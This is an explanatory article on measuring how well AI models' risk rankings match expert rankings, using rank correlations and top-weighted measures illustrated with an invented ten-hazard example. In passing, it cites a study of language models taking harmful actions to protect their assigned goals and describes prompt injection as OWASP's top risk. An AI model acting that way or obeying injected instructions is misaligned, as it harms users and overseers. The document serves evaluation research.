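# Comparing AI rankings of risks with expert rankings: which disagreements matter most

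## What is being compared when a model's ranking of risks is scored against experts?

Risk ranking is the practice of ordering possible harms by how bad they are, so that people with limited money and staff can deal with the worst first. Expert panels have long done this, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of it too. They rate hazards, decline some requests as too dangerous to answer, and grade the seriousness of software faults. To check a model's judgement, researchers compare its ranking with an expert ranking of the same items (the reference ranking) and reduce the comparison to one number, where 1 means perfect agreement.

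The usual measures of agreement between the two rankings are Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho and weighted kappa. All three are uniform, meaning that an error counts the same wherever it falls in the list. A model that swaps the two worst hazards gets the same score as one that swaps the two mildest. Top-weighted measures give more weight to errors near the top of the list. Which kind is more suitable depends a lot on what the list is for.

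### Hazards, requests and failures

Some lists contain hazards, meaning kinds of harm that might happen. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a Top 10 of the risks in software built on language models. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, ranks first. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, explain that organisations use the list to decide where to put their controls, tests and audits. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, find the same reasoning in two general standards: the US government's NIST framework for AI risk, which notes that organisations must triage because resources are finite, and ISO 31000, which advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood. *Evaluating the Reliability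 of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) had five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate the risks in standard security scenarios and compared their ratings with those of senior human specialists.

The items ranked can also be requests that people make to a chatbot, from harmless to dangerous. In 2025 McBain and colleagues tested chatbots on 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded from very low to very high risk. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, they put each question 100 times to each of three chatbots and collected 9,000 responses. A ranking can be inferred from how often a chatbot answers each question directly, since a low share means that it in effect treats the question as dangerous. None of the three gave a direct answer to a very-high-risk question. But HealthDay reported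 that the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- and high-risk questions did not differ statistically from the odds for very-low-risk ones. The implied ranking therefore separated the very-high-risk questions from the rest but showed little order among the others. Researchers also use such lists to test new products before or after release. *Beyond Simulations*, for example, reused the 30 questions to compare a mental-health chatbot, Ash, with several GPT models.

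Models can also grade the severity of failures that have already been found. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview searches software for security flaws and assigns each one a severity. Anthropic sends the flaws rated most severe to professional human reviewers before telling the software's maintainers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that in 198 manually reviewed cases, the reviewers gave exactly the model's severity 89% of the time and came within one level of it 98% of the time. The order of review matters because reviewers are scarce, and several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are severely short of capacity. The model's ranking could be scored against more than one reference, since Anthropic's public dashboard can show up to three severities for the same flaw, from the model, the outside security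 firm and the maintainer.

### Where the reference ranking comes from

Averaging a panel's ratings is a common way to get an expert ranking. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answered anonymously, saw the panel's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who puts 10 points on level 1, 20 on level 2, 30 on level 3, 20 on level 4 and 20 on level 5 gives the risk an expected severity of 3.2. Averaging these figures over the panel and sorting the risks by the result produces a reference ranking. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, so each average covers between 34 and 163 people.

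OWASP uses a smaller survey, in which about 29 practitioners scored each candidate risk and the organisers took the median rank. For the 2026 list, they gave the survey three-quarters of the weight and a ranking based on recorded incidents the other quarter, so even a list described as expert may not reflect expert judgment alone. In either case, a single ranking can hide considerable disagreement within the panel.

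Instead of asking for numbers, one can show judges two items and ask which is worse. A Bradley–Terry model turns a pile of such choices into a single scale. It gives each item i a value u(i), and sets the probability that a judge calls i worse than j at

P(i worse than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(i) − u(j)))

When two items have equal values, judges are equally likely to pick either one, and when the values differ by 1, judges pick the higher one about 73% of the time. A statistical fit finds the values that best match the choices, and sorting by value gives the ranking. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) used a model's own choices to fit one scale for the importance of goals and another for the severity of harms. The same arithmetic applies to experts' choices. The fit cannot reproduce circular choices, where judges call A worse than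 B, B worse than C and C worse than A, because it puts the items in a single order.

Comparing pairs is also an easy way to check a ranking produced by another method. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that act in physical settings, two models scored hazards from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores and grouped them into four levels. People then compared 30 pairs of hazards and agreed with the models' order for 28 of them (93.3%). But the two hazards in each pair always came from different levels, so the check didn't test the order within a level. Only five of the pairs compared a "severe" hazard with a "high" one, where a mistake would probably matter most.

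Ordered grades are the third source. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses prompts and responses that people had labelled Safe, Low, Medium or High. Software-security teams commonly use Low, Medium, High and Critical. Grades are quick to give but leave many ties. An expert who marks forty flaws High has not said which should come first.

### Tau and rho

Take any two items on a list. If the model and the experts put them in opposite order, they are a discordant pair, and if both put them in the same order they are a concordant pair. A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Kendall's tau is the number of concordant pairs, C, minus the number of discordant pairs, D, as a share of all pairs:

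τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for a list in exactly reverse order to 1 for an identical one. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) equivalently describes it in terms of the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one list into the other. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and statisticians use an adjusted version, tau-b, when there are many ties.

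Spearman's rho starts from how far each item has moved. Write d for the difference between an item's rank in the experts' list and its rank in the model's. For lists without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Because of the squaring, one item that moves three places adds 9 to the sum, while three items that move one place each add only 3. (With ties, one computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.)

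Tau and rho depend only on order. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* found that its five models broadly followed the experts' ratings from scenario to scenario but rated risk consistently lower. If a model rated every scenario lower than the experts did by the same amount, tau and rho would both be exactly 1, and those figures alone would not show that the model underestimates risk.

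Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho depend mostly on the part of the list that people care about least, because most of the pairs are there. In a list of n items, the worst item belongs to n − 1 pairs, or 2/n of the total. That is a fifth of the pairs in a list of ten, but only one in fifty in a list of a hundred. If a model ranks a hundred hazards perfectly except that it puts the worst one last, tau is still 0.96 and rho is 0.94.

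Vigna found something similar in real data when he ordered the roughly four million pages of English Wikipedia by several measures of importance. Harmonic centrality put the United States, the United Kingdom and World War II at the top, while closeness put Kharqan Rural District and Talageh-ye Sofla there. Tau between these two orderings was 0.92, the highest of any pair he compared, because they agree almost exactly on the vast majority of pages, which are lower down. Two other orderings shared most of their top twenty pages but had a tau of only 0.75.

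### Weighted kappa

When both sides hand out grades, the standard choice is weighted kappa, usually with quadratic weights. Let O(j,k) be the share of items that the experts put in grade j and the model in grade k. Let E(j,k) be the share one would expect there by chance, if the model and the experts graded independently but each kept their own mix of grades. Then

κ = 1 − Σ(j − k)² O(j,k) / Σ(j − k)² E(j,k)

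A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Unlike tau and rho, kappa falls when a model grades everything one step too low. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) checked a model's labels for AI incidents, including severity. It also computed kappa between the human raters and treated that as the highest kappa a model could reach.

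The weight (j − k)² depends on how far apart the two grades are and on nothing else. Confusing grade 1 with grade 2 costs 1. Confusing grade 4 with grade 5 also costs 1, and confusing 1 with 3 costs 4. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, work through a case in which two experts sorted 33 recordings of babies' heart rates into normal, suspicious and pathological. The experts disagreed on ten. In four the dispute was between normal and suspicious, and in six between suspicious and pathological. All ten add the same amount to the sum, though taking a pathological trace for a merely suspicious one is presumably the more dangerous slip. (The chance term does depend on how many items sit in each grade, so two studies with the same errors can end up with slightly different kappas. That has nothing to do with the top grade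 being more serious.)

Researchers in other fields have objected to weighting disagreements only by how far apart the grades are. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, a study of ratings of how hospital staff treat patients, notes that linear and quadratic weights are "invariant to position on the scale". The researchers thought that position did affect how serious a disagreement was, and wrote their own weights. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) records a similar objection from essay marking, where the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, and then sets it aside. Vanbelle and colleagues make the more general objection that the numbers on grades are only labels, so any distance between them is arbitrary.

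The assumption of equal steps looks especially weak for severity grades. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, "substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" means up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" means more than a million. Kappa would penalize a one-grade error equally at either boundary.

### Ten hazards and four models

A small invented example lets us work all this out by hand. Experts have ranked ten hazards, numbered 1 to 10 from worst to mildest, with severities of 100, 30, 10, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. These severities are rounded, and no two hazards are tied. Four models, A to D, rank the same hazards, and each makes one kind of mistake.

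| Model | Its order | The mistake | Discordant pairs | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Reverses the top three | 3 of 45 | 0.867 | 0.952 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 9, 8 | Reverses the bottom three | 3 of 45 | 0.867 | 0.952 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Drops the worst hazard to fourth | 3 of 45 | 0.867 | 0.927 |
| D | 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Raises the fourth hazard to first | 3 of 45 | 0.867 | 0.927 |

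Model A reverses the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, and Model B reverses 8–9, 8–10 and 9–10. Model C ranks hazard 1 below hazards 2, 3 and 4, and Model D ranks hazard 4 above hazards 1, 2 and 3. Each model therefore has three discordant pairs and 42 concordant ones, so tau is (42 − 3)/45 = 0.867 for all four.

Rho does distinguish these models, but not by how much harm is at stake. In Models A and B, two hazards move two places each, so Σd² is 8 and rho is 1 − 48/990 = 0.952. In Models C and D, one hazard moves three places and three hazards move one place each, so Σd² is 12 and rho is 1 − 72/990 = 0.927. A model that dropped hazard 7 to last place would also score 0.927.

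Weighted kappa doesn't distinguish the four models either. If each list is split into five grades of two hazards each, from grade 5 for the top two to grade 1 for the bottom two, every model puts exactly two hazards one grade away from where the experts put them. The average squared error is 0.2 and the error expected by chance is 4, so kappa is 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95 for all four.

Model C's mistake is a miss, meaning that it ranks an item lower when the experts put that item near the top. Model D's is a false alarm, since it puts an item near the top that the experts rank lower. Tau and rho cannot distinguish these two models because both measures give the same result whichever list is the reference, and swapping the experts' list with Model D's would turn the false alarm into Model C's miss.

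Both mistakes happen in practice. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) had three models grade the actions of AI agents on a severity scale that starts at L0. All three had a weighted kappa above 0.8 against the reference grades, which the paper describes as excellent. But all three graded every L6 sequence of actions as L4, because they identified the worst single action and missed the later step that made it worse.

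Claude Mythos Preview raised false alarms when it rated the severity of software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, the model rated eight of 27 flaws in a public catalogue Critical, but only one of those eight ratings held up after maintainers and independent scorers had looked. Of the 14 flaws with mismatched grades, the model had overstated the severity of 13. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, reported 89% exact agreement with their contractors. The two samples are different, so we can't attribute the whole gap to who did the checking, but the choice of reference may well account for part of it.

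In the invented example, suppose an organisation can afford to deal with only one hazard and picks the one its model ranks first. If severities can be added, it removes 100 units of harm using Model B's list, 30 using Model C's, 10 using Model A's and 5 using Model D's. If it can afford to deal with three hazards, it removes 140 of the 158 units using either Model A or Model B. Model D is close behind with 135, because its false alarm displaced only hazard 3. Model C removes only 45, because its top three leave out the worst hazard. Other measures do separate the four models, but the organisation could not tell from a tau of 0.867 that it should avoid Model D when it has money for one hazard and Model C when it has money for three.

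## How do top-weighted measures make errors near the top count for more?

Most top-weighted measures come from information retrieval, the study of search engines. People rarely look past the first few search results, so researchers comparing two lists of results wanted a score that depended mainly on the top few. The same measures work for hazards, with the worst hazard in place of the best search result.

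Four top-weighted measures are in common use. AP correlation and weighted Kendall's tau count discordant pairs, as tau does, but give more weight to some pairs than others. Rank-biased overlap measures how many items the tops of the two lists share. nDCG adds up the severity of the hazards on the model's list, giving less weight to those further down. In the ten-hazard example, tau was the same for Model A (top three reversed), Model B (bottom three reversed), Model C (worst hazard dropped to fourth) and Model D (fourth hazard raised to first).

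### AP correlation

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, built AP correlation, or tau-AP, from average precision, a standard score for search results. Pick any hazard on the model's list except the first, and then pick one of the hazards above it. Tau-AP depends on p′, the probability that the experts also put the second hazard above the first. If C(i) is the number of hazards above position i that the experts would also put above the hazard at position i, then

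p′ = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ C(i) / (i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

τ_AP = 2p′ − 1

Model A's list begins 3, 2, 1. The second and third positions both score 0, because every hazard above them should be below. The other seven positions score 1 each, so p′ is 7/9 and tau-AP is 0.556. Model B's first error comes at position nine, which scores 7/8 because seven of the eight hazards above it belong there. Its last position scores 7/9, and its tau-AP is 0.923.

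Each discordant pair has a weight of 1/(i − 1), where i is the position of the lower of the two hazards on the model's list. A discordant pair in the first two places therefore counts nine times as much as one that involves the last place.

Yilmaz and colleagues proved that tau-AP equals tau on average when errors are spread evenly through the list, and is lower when errors are more common near the top. They tested it on TREC 8, one round of an annual evaluation of search systems, by comparing the full ranking of the systems with a second ranking based on far fewer human judgements of relevance. Tau was 0.733 across all the systems but −0.378 among the ten best, meaning that the second ranking put more pairs of those ten in the wrong order than in the right order. Tau-AP for all the systems was 0.609. When they turned both rankings upside down, which moved the errors to the bottom, tau stayed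 at 0.733 and tau-AP rose to 0.760.

Search researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9. In data from TREC 7, Yilmaz and colleagues found a tau of 0.954 between two rankings of systems, although the system ranked first in one was eleventh in the other. Tau-AP was 0.864, below the 0.9 threshold.

Tau-AP has a drawback for hazards, though, because it gives the same score however far the worst hazard falls, provided the others stay in order. Model C puts the worst hazard fourth, with three hazards wrongly above it. That position scores 0, the others all score 1, and tau-AP is 0.778. Tau-AP would also be 0.778 for a model that only swapped the top two hazards, and for one that put the worst hazard last and kept the other nine in order. Tau would be 0.956 for the first of these models and 0.600 for the second, so tau-AP is more lenient than tau when a model puts the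 worst hazard last.

A false alarm lowers the score more the further the model raises the hazard. Model D scores 0.593 for raising the fourth hazard to first, and a model that raised the tenth hazard to first would score 0.371.

Misses and false alarms are scored differently because the formula counts down the model's list. Counting down the experts' list instead swaps the scores of Models C and D. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest averaging the two versions when neither list is the true ranking, which gives both models 0.685. A reported tau-AP is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which list supplied the positions.

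### Weighted tau

A more general approach is to choose a weight for every pair. According to Vigna, Grace Shieh proposed this in 1998 for judging structural-engineering software, where agreement on the most important variables mattered most. The formula is

τ_w = 1 − 2 × (total weight of discordant pairs) / (total weight of all pairs)

With equal weights, weighted tau is the same as ordinary tau. Vigna recommends hyperbolic weights, in which each item weighs 1/rank, here using the experts' ranks, and a pair weighs the sum of its two items. The pair ranked 1 and 2 weighs 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and the pair ranked 9 and 10 weighs 1/9 + 1/10 = 0.211. All 45 pairs together weigh 26.36. Model A's three discordant pairs weigh 1.5, 1.333 and 0.833, so its weighted tau is 1 − 2 × 3.667/26.36 = 0.722. Model B's three discordant pairs weigh 0.672 in total, so its weighted tau is 0.949.

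Shieh multiplied the two items' weights instead of adding them. Vigna objects that this makes a mix-up between the first and last items count for almost nothing. In the ten-hazard example, multiplying gives the pair 1–10 a weight of 1 × 1/10 = 0.1, less than the 0.167 for the pair 2–3. Adding gives them 1.1 and 0.833. Ranking the mildest hazard above the worst is surely a more serious error than swapping the second and third, so adding seems the better choice for risk.

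The rate at which the weights should fall is more a matter of judgement. Vigna tried three rates on the Wikipedia rankings. With hyperbolic weights, the misleading correlation of 0.92 between harmonic centrality and closeness fell to 0.28, and the correlation of 0.75 between PageRank and a count of incoming links rose to 0.95. Weights that fell more slowly, with the logarithm of rank, gave almost the same results as plain tau. Weights that fell faster, with the square of rank, made the lower part of the list count for so little that every sensible ordering looked identical, with correlations of about 1.00.

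D'Alberto and Dasdan (2011), in *On the Weakenesses of Correlation Measures used for Search Engines' Results*, also added the weights of the two items. They tried steep weights on pairs of short lists. The weighted scores responded more strongly than the unweighted ones when the lists agreed near the top, but less strongly when the lists ran in opposite directions. D'Alberto and Dasdan concluded that the right weights depend on the context and would need tuning against human feedback, and they gave every item a weight of 1 for the rest of the paper.

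The weights also depend on whose ranks are used. With the experts' ranks, hazard 1 has a weight of 1 wherever the model ranks it, so Model C's miss lowers its score to 0.690. Model D's false alarm involves hazard 4, which has a weight of only 1/4, so Model D scores 0.804. With the model's ranks, hazard 4 has a weight of 1 on Model D's list and hazard 1 has a weight of only 1/4 on Model C's, so the two scores swap. A researcher should therefore take the weights from the experts' list if misses matter most, or from the model's list if false alarms do.

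Vigna averages the two versions when there is no true ranking, which is reasonable for web pages. When experts have supplied a reference ranking, averaging removes the distinction between a miss and a false alarm. In the example, it gives Models C and D the same score, 0.747.

Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Weighting by Tying*, argue that most weighted correlations lack desirable formal properties. They propose treating neighbouring positions as partly tied instead of giving each pair a weight. First and second place might be fully distinct, while 14th and 15th might be 90% tied, so that a swap between them would hardly count. Treating every position below some cut-off as fully tied makes the measure depend only on the top of the list. The method can also emphasise both ends of a list, which could suit a researcher who wants to know which hazards are safe to ignore as well as which are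 worst.

### Rank-biased overlap

Tau and its weighted versions need both lists to contain the same items. That is a problem if researchers ask a model to name the ten worst hazards in its own words, because some of its answers may not be on the experts' list at all. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their members. Let A(d) be the share of the top d items that the two lists have in common. Then

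RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A(d), summed over every depth d

The parameter p, which lies between 0 and 1, is the probability that an imagined reader going down both lists from the top continues after each item. RBO is the average overlap between the two lists at the depth where the reader stops. The reader gets through 10 items on average when p is 0.9, and 3.3 when p is 0.7. The overlap at depth one, which is whether the lists agree on the worst hazard, has 10% of the weight in the score when p is 0.9 and 30% when p is 0.7.

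The sum runs on forever, while real lists stop. The extrapolated form, which researchers usually report, assumes that the overlap at the last depth k would continue:

RBO_ext = A(k) p^k + (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A(d), summed from d = 1 to k

Model A has no overlap with the experts at depth one, because its first hazard is number 3. At depth two, the lists share one hazard of two. From depth three onwards, the overlap is complete. With p at 0.9, Model A loses 0.1 at depth one and 0.045 at depth two, and scores 0.855. Model B has small gaps only at depths eight and nine, and scores 0.989. Models C and D both have overlaps of 0, 1/2 and 2/3 before reaching 1 at depth four, so they score the same, 0.828. No value of p can separate them, because the overlap between two lists is the same whichever one is the reference.

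Lowering p to 0.7 gives 0.595 for Model A, 0.995 for Model B and 0.546 for Models C and D. The order of the models stays the same here, but changing p can change the order. Suppose one model swaps the top two hazards and gets everything else right, while another gets the worst hazard right and ranks the remaining nine in reverse. With p at 0.9, the first model scores 0.900 and the second 0.715. With p at 0.5, they score 0.500 and 0.705. At very low values of p, the score depends almost entirely on whether a model names the worst hazard, so researchers should choose p before seeing the results and report scores for at least two values of p.

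RBO can compare lists that share few items, but the score may not be very informative. D'Alberto and Dasdan found that for more than 80% of queries, two major search engines had at most three results in common. They concluded that measures of this general type were useless in that setting, and compared the contents of the pages instead. If a model and a panel describe hazards in different words, someone probably has to match the descriptions before any of these scores is useful.

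Researchers have since extended the same idea to other kinds of comparison. *Rank-Biased Quality Measurement for Sets and Rankings* introduces rank-biased recall, which compares an unordered set with a reference ranking. It could suit a model that flags some hazards as serious without ranking them. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* describes a software package that includes RBO, rank-biased recall and two other measures.

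### nDCG

None of the measures so far takes account of how severe the hazards are. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which goes back to work by Järvelin and Kekäläinen in 2002, does use severities. It gives each item a gain, divides the gain by a discount that grows with the item's position on the model's list, and adds up the results. It then divides the total by the total for the ideal order. In the form that most people now use,

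DCG = Σ gain(i) / log₂(i + 1), nDCG = DCG / DCG of the ideal order

The discounts for the first four positions are 1, 1.585, 2 and 2.322. With the severities as gains, the experts' order has a DCG of 100/1 + 30/1.585 + 10/2 + ... = 130.6. Model A's order has a DCG of 10/1 + 30/1.585 + 100/2 + ... = 85.6, so its nDCG is 85.6/130.6 = 0.655. Model B's nDCG is 0.9998 because the only hazards it moves have severities of 1 and 2. Model C gets 0.661 and Model D gets 0.704.

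Model C scores slightly higher than Model A even though it ranks the worst hazard one place lower. It has hazard 2, with a severity of 30, in first place, where Model A has hazard 3, with a severity of 10. That just outweighs the difference in where hazard 1 ended up. I doubt

 that a gap of 0.006 means much in practice.

The scores also depend heavily on settings that papers don't always report:

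| Version of nDCG | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severities as gains, log₂(i + 1) discount | 0.655 | 1.000 | 0.661 | 0.704 |
| Severities as gains, original 2002 discount | 0.769 | 1.000 | 0.682 | 0.931 |
| Gains of 10 for the worst hazard down to 1 for the mildest | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.952 |
| Severities as gains, first three positions only | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.670 |

The original discount was log₂(i), starting from the second position. Because log₂(2) is 1, the first two positions both count in full, and swapping the two worst hazards does not lower the score. Model D, which ranks the worst hazard second, therefore rises to 0.931, and Model C now has the lowest score.

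In the third row, the gains fall evenly from 10 to 1. All four models now score above 0.95, and Model D is the lowest. The logarithmic discount is gentle, since tenth place still counts for 29% as much as first. Most of nDCG's top-weighting in this example comes from the severities, so a measure that uses ranks or a narrow scale of grades as gains may be barely top-weighted.

The last row sums only the first three positions, a version usually written nDCG@3. Model C scores very low on this measure because it ranks the worst hazard fourth, so that hazard adds nothing to the sum.

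### Comparing the scores

The next table summarizes the main results. Its last two columns give the average score of a randomly ordered list and the score of a reversed list.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Random order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0 | −1 |
| Tau-AP | 0.556 | 0.923 | 0.778 | 0.593 | 0 | −1 |
| Weighted tau, experts' ranks | 0.722 | 0.949 | 0.690 | 0.804 | 0 | −1 |
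| Weighted tau, model's ranks | 0.722 | 0.949 | 0.804 | 0.690 | 0 | −1 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.989 | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.651 | 0.512 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.595 | 0.995 | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.324 | 0.111 |
| nDCG, severities as gains | 0.655 | 1.000 | 0.661 | 0.704 | 0.550 | 0.374 |

Every top-weighted measure ranks Model B first, as it should, because Model B's only errors are at the bottom. The model ranked last depends on the measure. Tau-AP and nDCG rank Model A last, weighted tau ranks Model C or Model D last depending on whose ranks supply the weights, and RBO ties Models C and D for last. Top-weighted measures therefore differ in how they treat a miss or a false alarm at the top.

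A score means little unless you know the measure. A random list of these ten hazards averages 0.651 on RBO and 0 on tau-AP, so Model A's 0.855 on RBO is not necessarily a better result than its 0.556 on tau-AP. Even a list in reverse order gets 0.512 on RBO when p is 0.9. RBO can be 0 only if the lists have no items in common. Here both lists contain the same ten hazards, so the overlap at depth ten is always complete, and the extrapolated form gives every model 0.349 for ranks beyond the tenth, which these lists don't have.

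Vigna similarly argues that RBO isn't really a correlation. A correlation should reach its minimum when one list is the reverse of the other, but RBO can't express that condition because its designers defined it for infinite lists. nDCG's lowest possible score is high for a different reason. All the gains are positive and the discount shrinks them only gradually down the list, so a model gets credit for a fair amount of severity whatever order it ranks the risks in.

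One simple remedy is to subtract the average score for random order and divide by the most that a model could gain over it:

adjusted score = (score − random average) / (1 − random average)

On this scale, 0 means no better than chance and 1 still means perfect agreement. Model A's RBO at p = 0.9 falls from 0.855 to 0.584, and its nDCG falls from 0.655 to 0.235. Models C and D both fall to 0.507 on RBO. On nDCG, C falls to 0.248 and D to 0.342. The adjustment doesn't change the order of the models on any measure, but it shows that an nDCG of 0.66 is a poor result on this list.

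### Standardising weighted correlations

The weighted correlations in the table average zero for random lists because each takes its weights from one list at a time. If the experts' list fixes the weights and the model's order is random, every pair is equally likely to be concordant or discordant, so the gains and losses cancel on average. Averaging two such scores, as Vigna does, also gives an expected score of zero.

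Some weighted correlations instead combine weights from both lists within a single score, and these don't average zero. Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, examines versions of tau and rho of this kind. In one of them, each item's weight is the sum of 1/rank on the first list and 1/rank on the second, and each pair's weight is the product of its two items' weights. (Lombardo calls this "additive" because it adds across the two lists. Vigna's weights are additive in another sense, since they add across the two items in a pair.)

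Random lists score below zero on this version because the most heavily weighted pairs are discordant more often than not. Suppose the experts rank hazard X first and the model ranks hazard Y first. Both hazards get a heavy weight because each is at the top of one list. The pair X–Y must be discordant, since the experts rank X above Y and the model ranks Y above X. If both lists start with the same hazard, only that hazard gets a first-place weight, so no pair is made up of two first-place hazards.

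For ten items, the average score over all possible orders is −0.108. With weights of 1/rank² it is −0.366, because more of the total weight goes to the top items. The average also moves further from zero as lists get longer. Lombardo's fitted formula gives about −0.14 for 24 items, the number of risks that Saeri's panel rated. A model that scored 0 on such a list would do somewhat better than chance, and scores from lists of different lengths would not be directly comparable.

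Lombardo proposes a function g that converts the raw score into one that averages zero. It also has to leave −1 and 1 where they are, so that reverse order and perfect agreement keep their usual scores. A straight line can't do this, because the only line that keeps both ends fixed leaves every other score unchanged too. Lombardo therefore joins two quadratic curves at the raw average, m:

g(x) = g₀ + g₁(x − m) + g₂(x − m)² for x below m

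g(x) = g₀ + g₁(x − m) + h₂(x − m)² for x at or above m

The constants make the two curves meet smoothly, rise from −1 to 1 and average zero over all possible orders. They are calculated from the average of the raw scores, their variance, and how much of that variance comes from scores below the average. For lists of up to ten items, Lombardo calculated these three values exactly by going through every order (about 3.6 million for ten items). For longer lists, the method estimates them from random samples and a fitted curve. g does not change a measure that already treats high and low scores symmetrically, such as ordinary tau or rho.

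Lombardo tested the correction on a ranking of films by average viewer rating. With 1/rank weights, a random ranking of the same films had a weighted tau of −0.275 before the correction, which might look like real disagreement, and 0.001 after it. Another ranking matched the reference except that one film had moved from one end of the list to the other. Its ordinary tau was 0.997, while its weighted tau was 0.755 before the correction and 0.762 after it, so the correction kept the penalty for a serious error at the top.

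The correction made much more difference with steeper weights of 1/(rank + 1)². It raised the score of the ranking with one misplaced film from 0.266 to 0.772, and that of the random ranking from −0.526 to 0.015. On a weighted version of rho with the same weights, it raised the random ranking's score from −0.715 to −0.141, which is still further from zero. That isn't necessarily a fault in the method, since g makes the average over all orders zero, and any one random list can still score above or below zero.

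Because g always rises, it can't change which of two models scores higher on the same list with the same weights. Lombardo's version of tau gives 0.387 for Model A, 0.979 for Model B and 0.496 for both Model C and Model D. Standardising would keep the models in the same order and leave C and D tied. Once the weights come equally from both lists, no later correction can recover the difference between missing the worst hazard and raising a false alarm.

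## When should errors near the top count for more?

Whether errors near the top should count for more depends on how people will use the list. Suppose a model ranks ten hazards and a security team has time to deal with only the first three. Then it matters only which hazards are in the top three. Their order makes no difference because the team will deal with all of them, and neither does the order of the other seven, which the team will ignore.

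### A fixed budget

Let k be the number of items that will get attention, and suppose the experts have marked the items that deserve it. Two standard measures are

precision at k = deserving items in the model's top k / k

recall at k = deserving items in the model's top k / all deserving items

Researchers who study software flaws use both under other names. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), "efficiency" means precision and "coverage" means recall.

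In the ten-hazard example, let the deserving items be the experts' own top three. Models A and B then score 1 on both measures at k = 3, and Models C and D score 2/3. But Model C leaves out the worst hazard and Model D only the third worst. To separate them, one needs the severities:

severity covered at k = total severity of the model's top k / total severity of the list

From the earlier totals, that is 89% for Models A and B, 85% for Model D and 28% for Model C. The loss from a wrong choice is the severity of the hazard left out minus the severity of the hazard that replaced it. This loss is 100 − 5 = 95 units for Model C and 10 − 5 = 5 units for Model D.

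Tau-AP is top-weighted, but it scores Model C (0.778) well above Models D (0.593) and A (0.556). A team that used tau-AP to choose between A and C would pick C, which covers a third as much severity as A. Tau-AP penalises Model A heavily for the order within its top three, which this team doesn't care about.

Even measures designed for the top k can have this problem. In *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010) assign a weight to each swap between neighbouring positions, and one of their schemes gives equal weight to swaps near the top and zero weight to those below. If each swap down to the one between third and fourth place has a weight of 1, Models A, C and D are all the same distance from the experts. If only the swap across the cut has any weight, Model A's distance falls to zero, as it should for this team.

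The verdict also changes with the budget. The table gives the units of severity covered.

| k | A | B | C | D | Covers least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 5 | D |
| 2 | 40 | 130 | 40 | 105 | A and C |
| 3 | 140 | 140 | 45 | 135 | C |
| 4 | 145 | 145 | 145 | 145 | All equal |
| 8 | 156 | 155 | 156 | 156 | B |

Every model is the worst choice, or tied for worst, at some budget, but Model B falls behind by one unit and Model C by 95.

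Those gaps are large because the severities fall steeply. If they fell evenly from 10 to 1 instead, Models A and B would cover 27 units at k = 3, Model D 26 and Model C 24. Model C would still be last, but not by much. If all ten hazards were equally severe, any three would cover the same total severity.

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) compared two rankings of newly published software flaws. One used CVSS, the standard severity score, and the other used EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The paper selected 5% of the flaws using each ranking and counted how many of these the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited over the next 180 days. For flaws published in 2025, each selection contained 1,919 flaws, and CISA later listed 40 of the eligible flaws. The EPSS selection included 16 of those 40, and the CVSS selection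 included 5.

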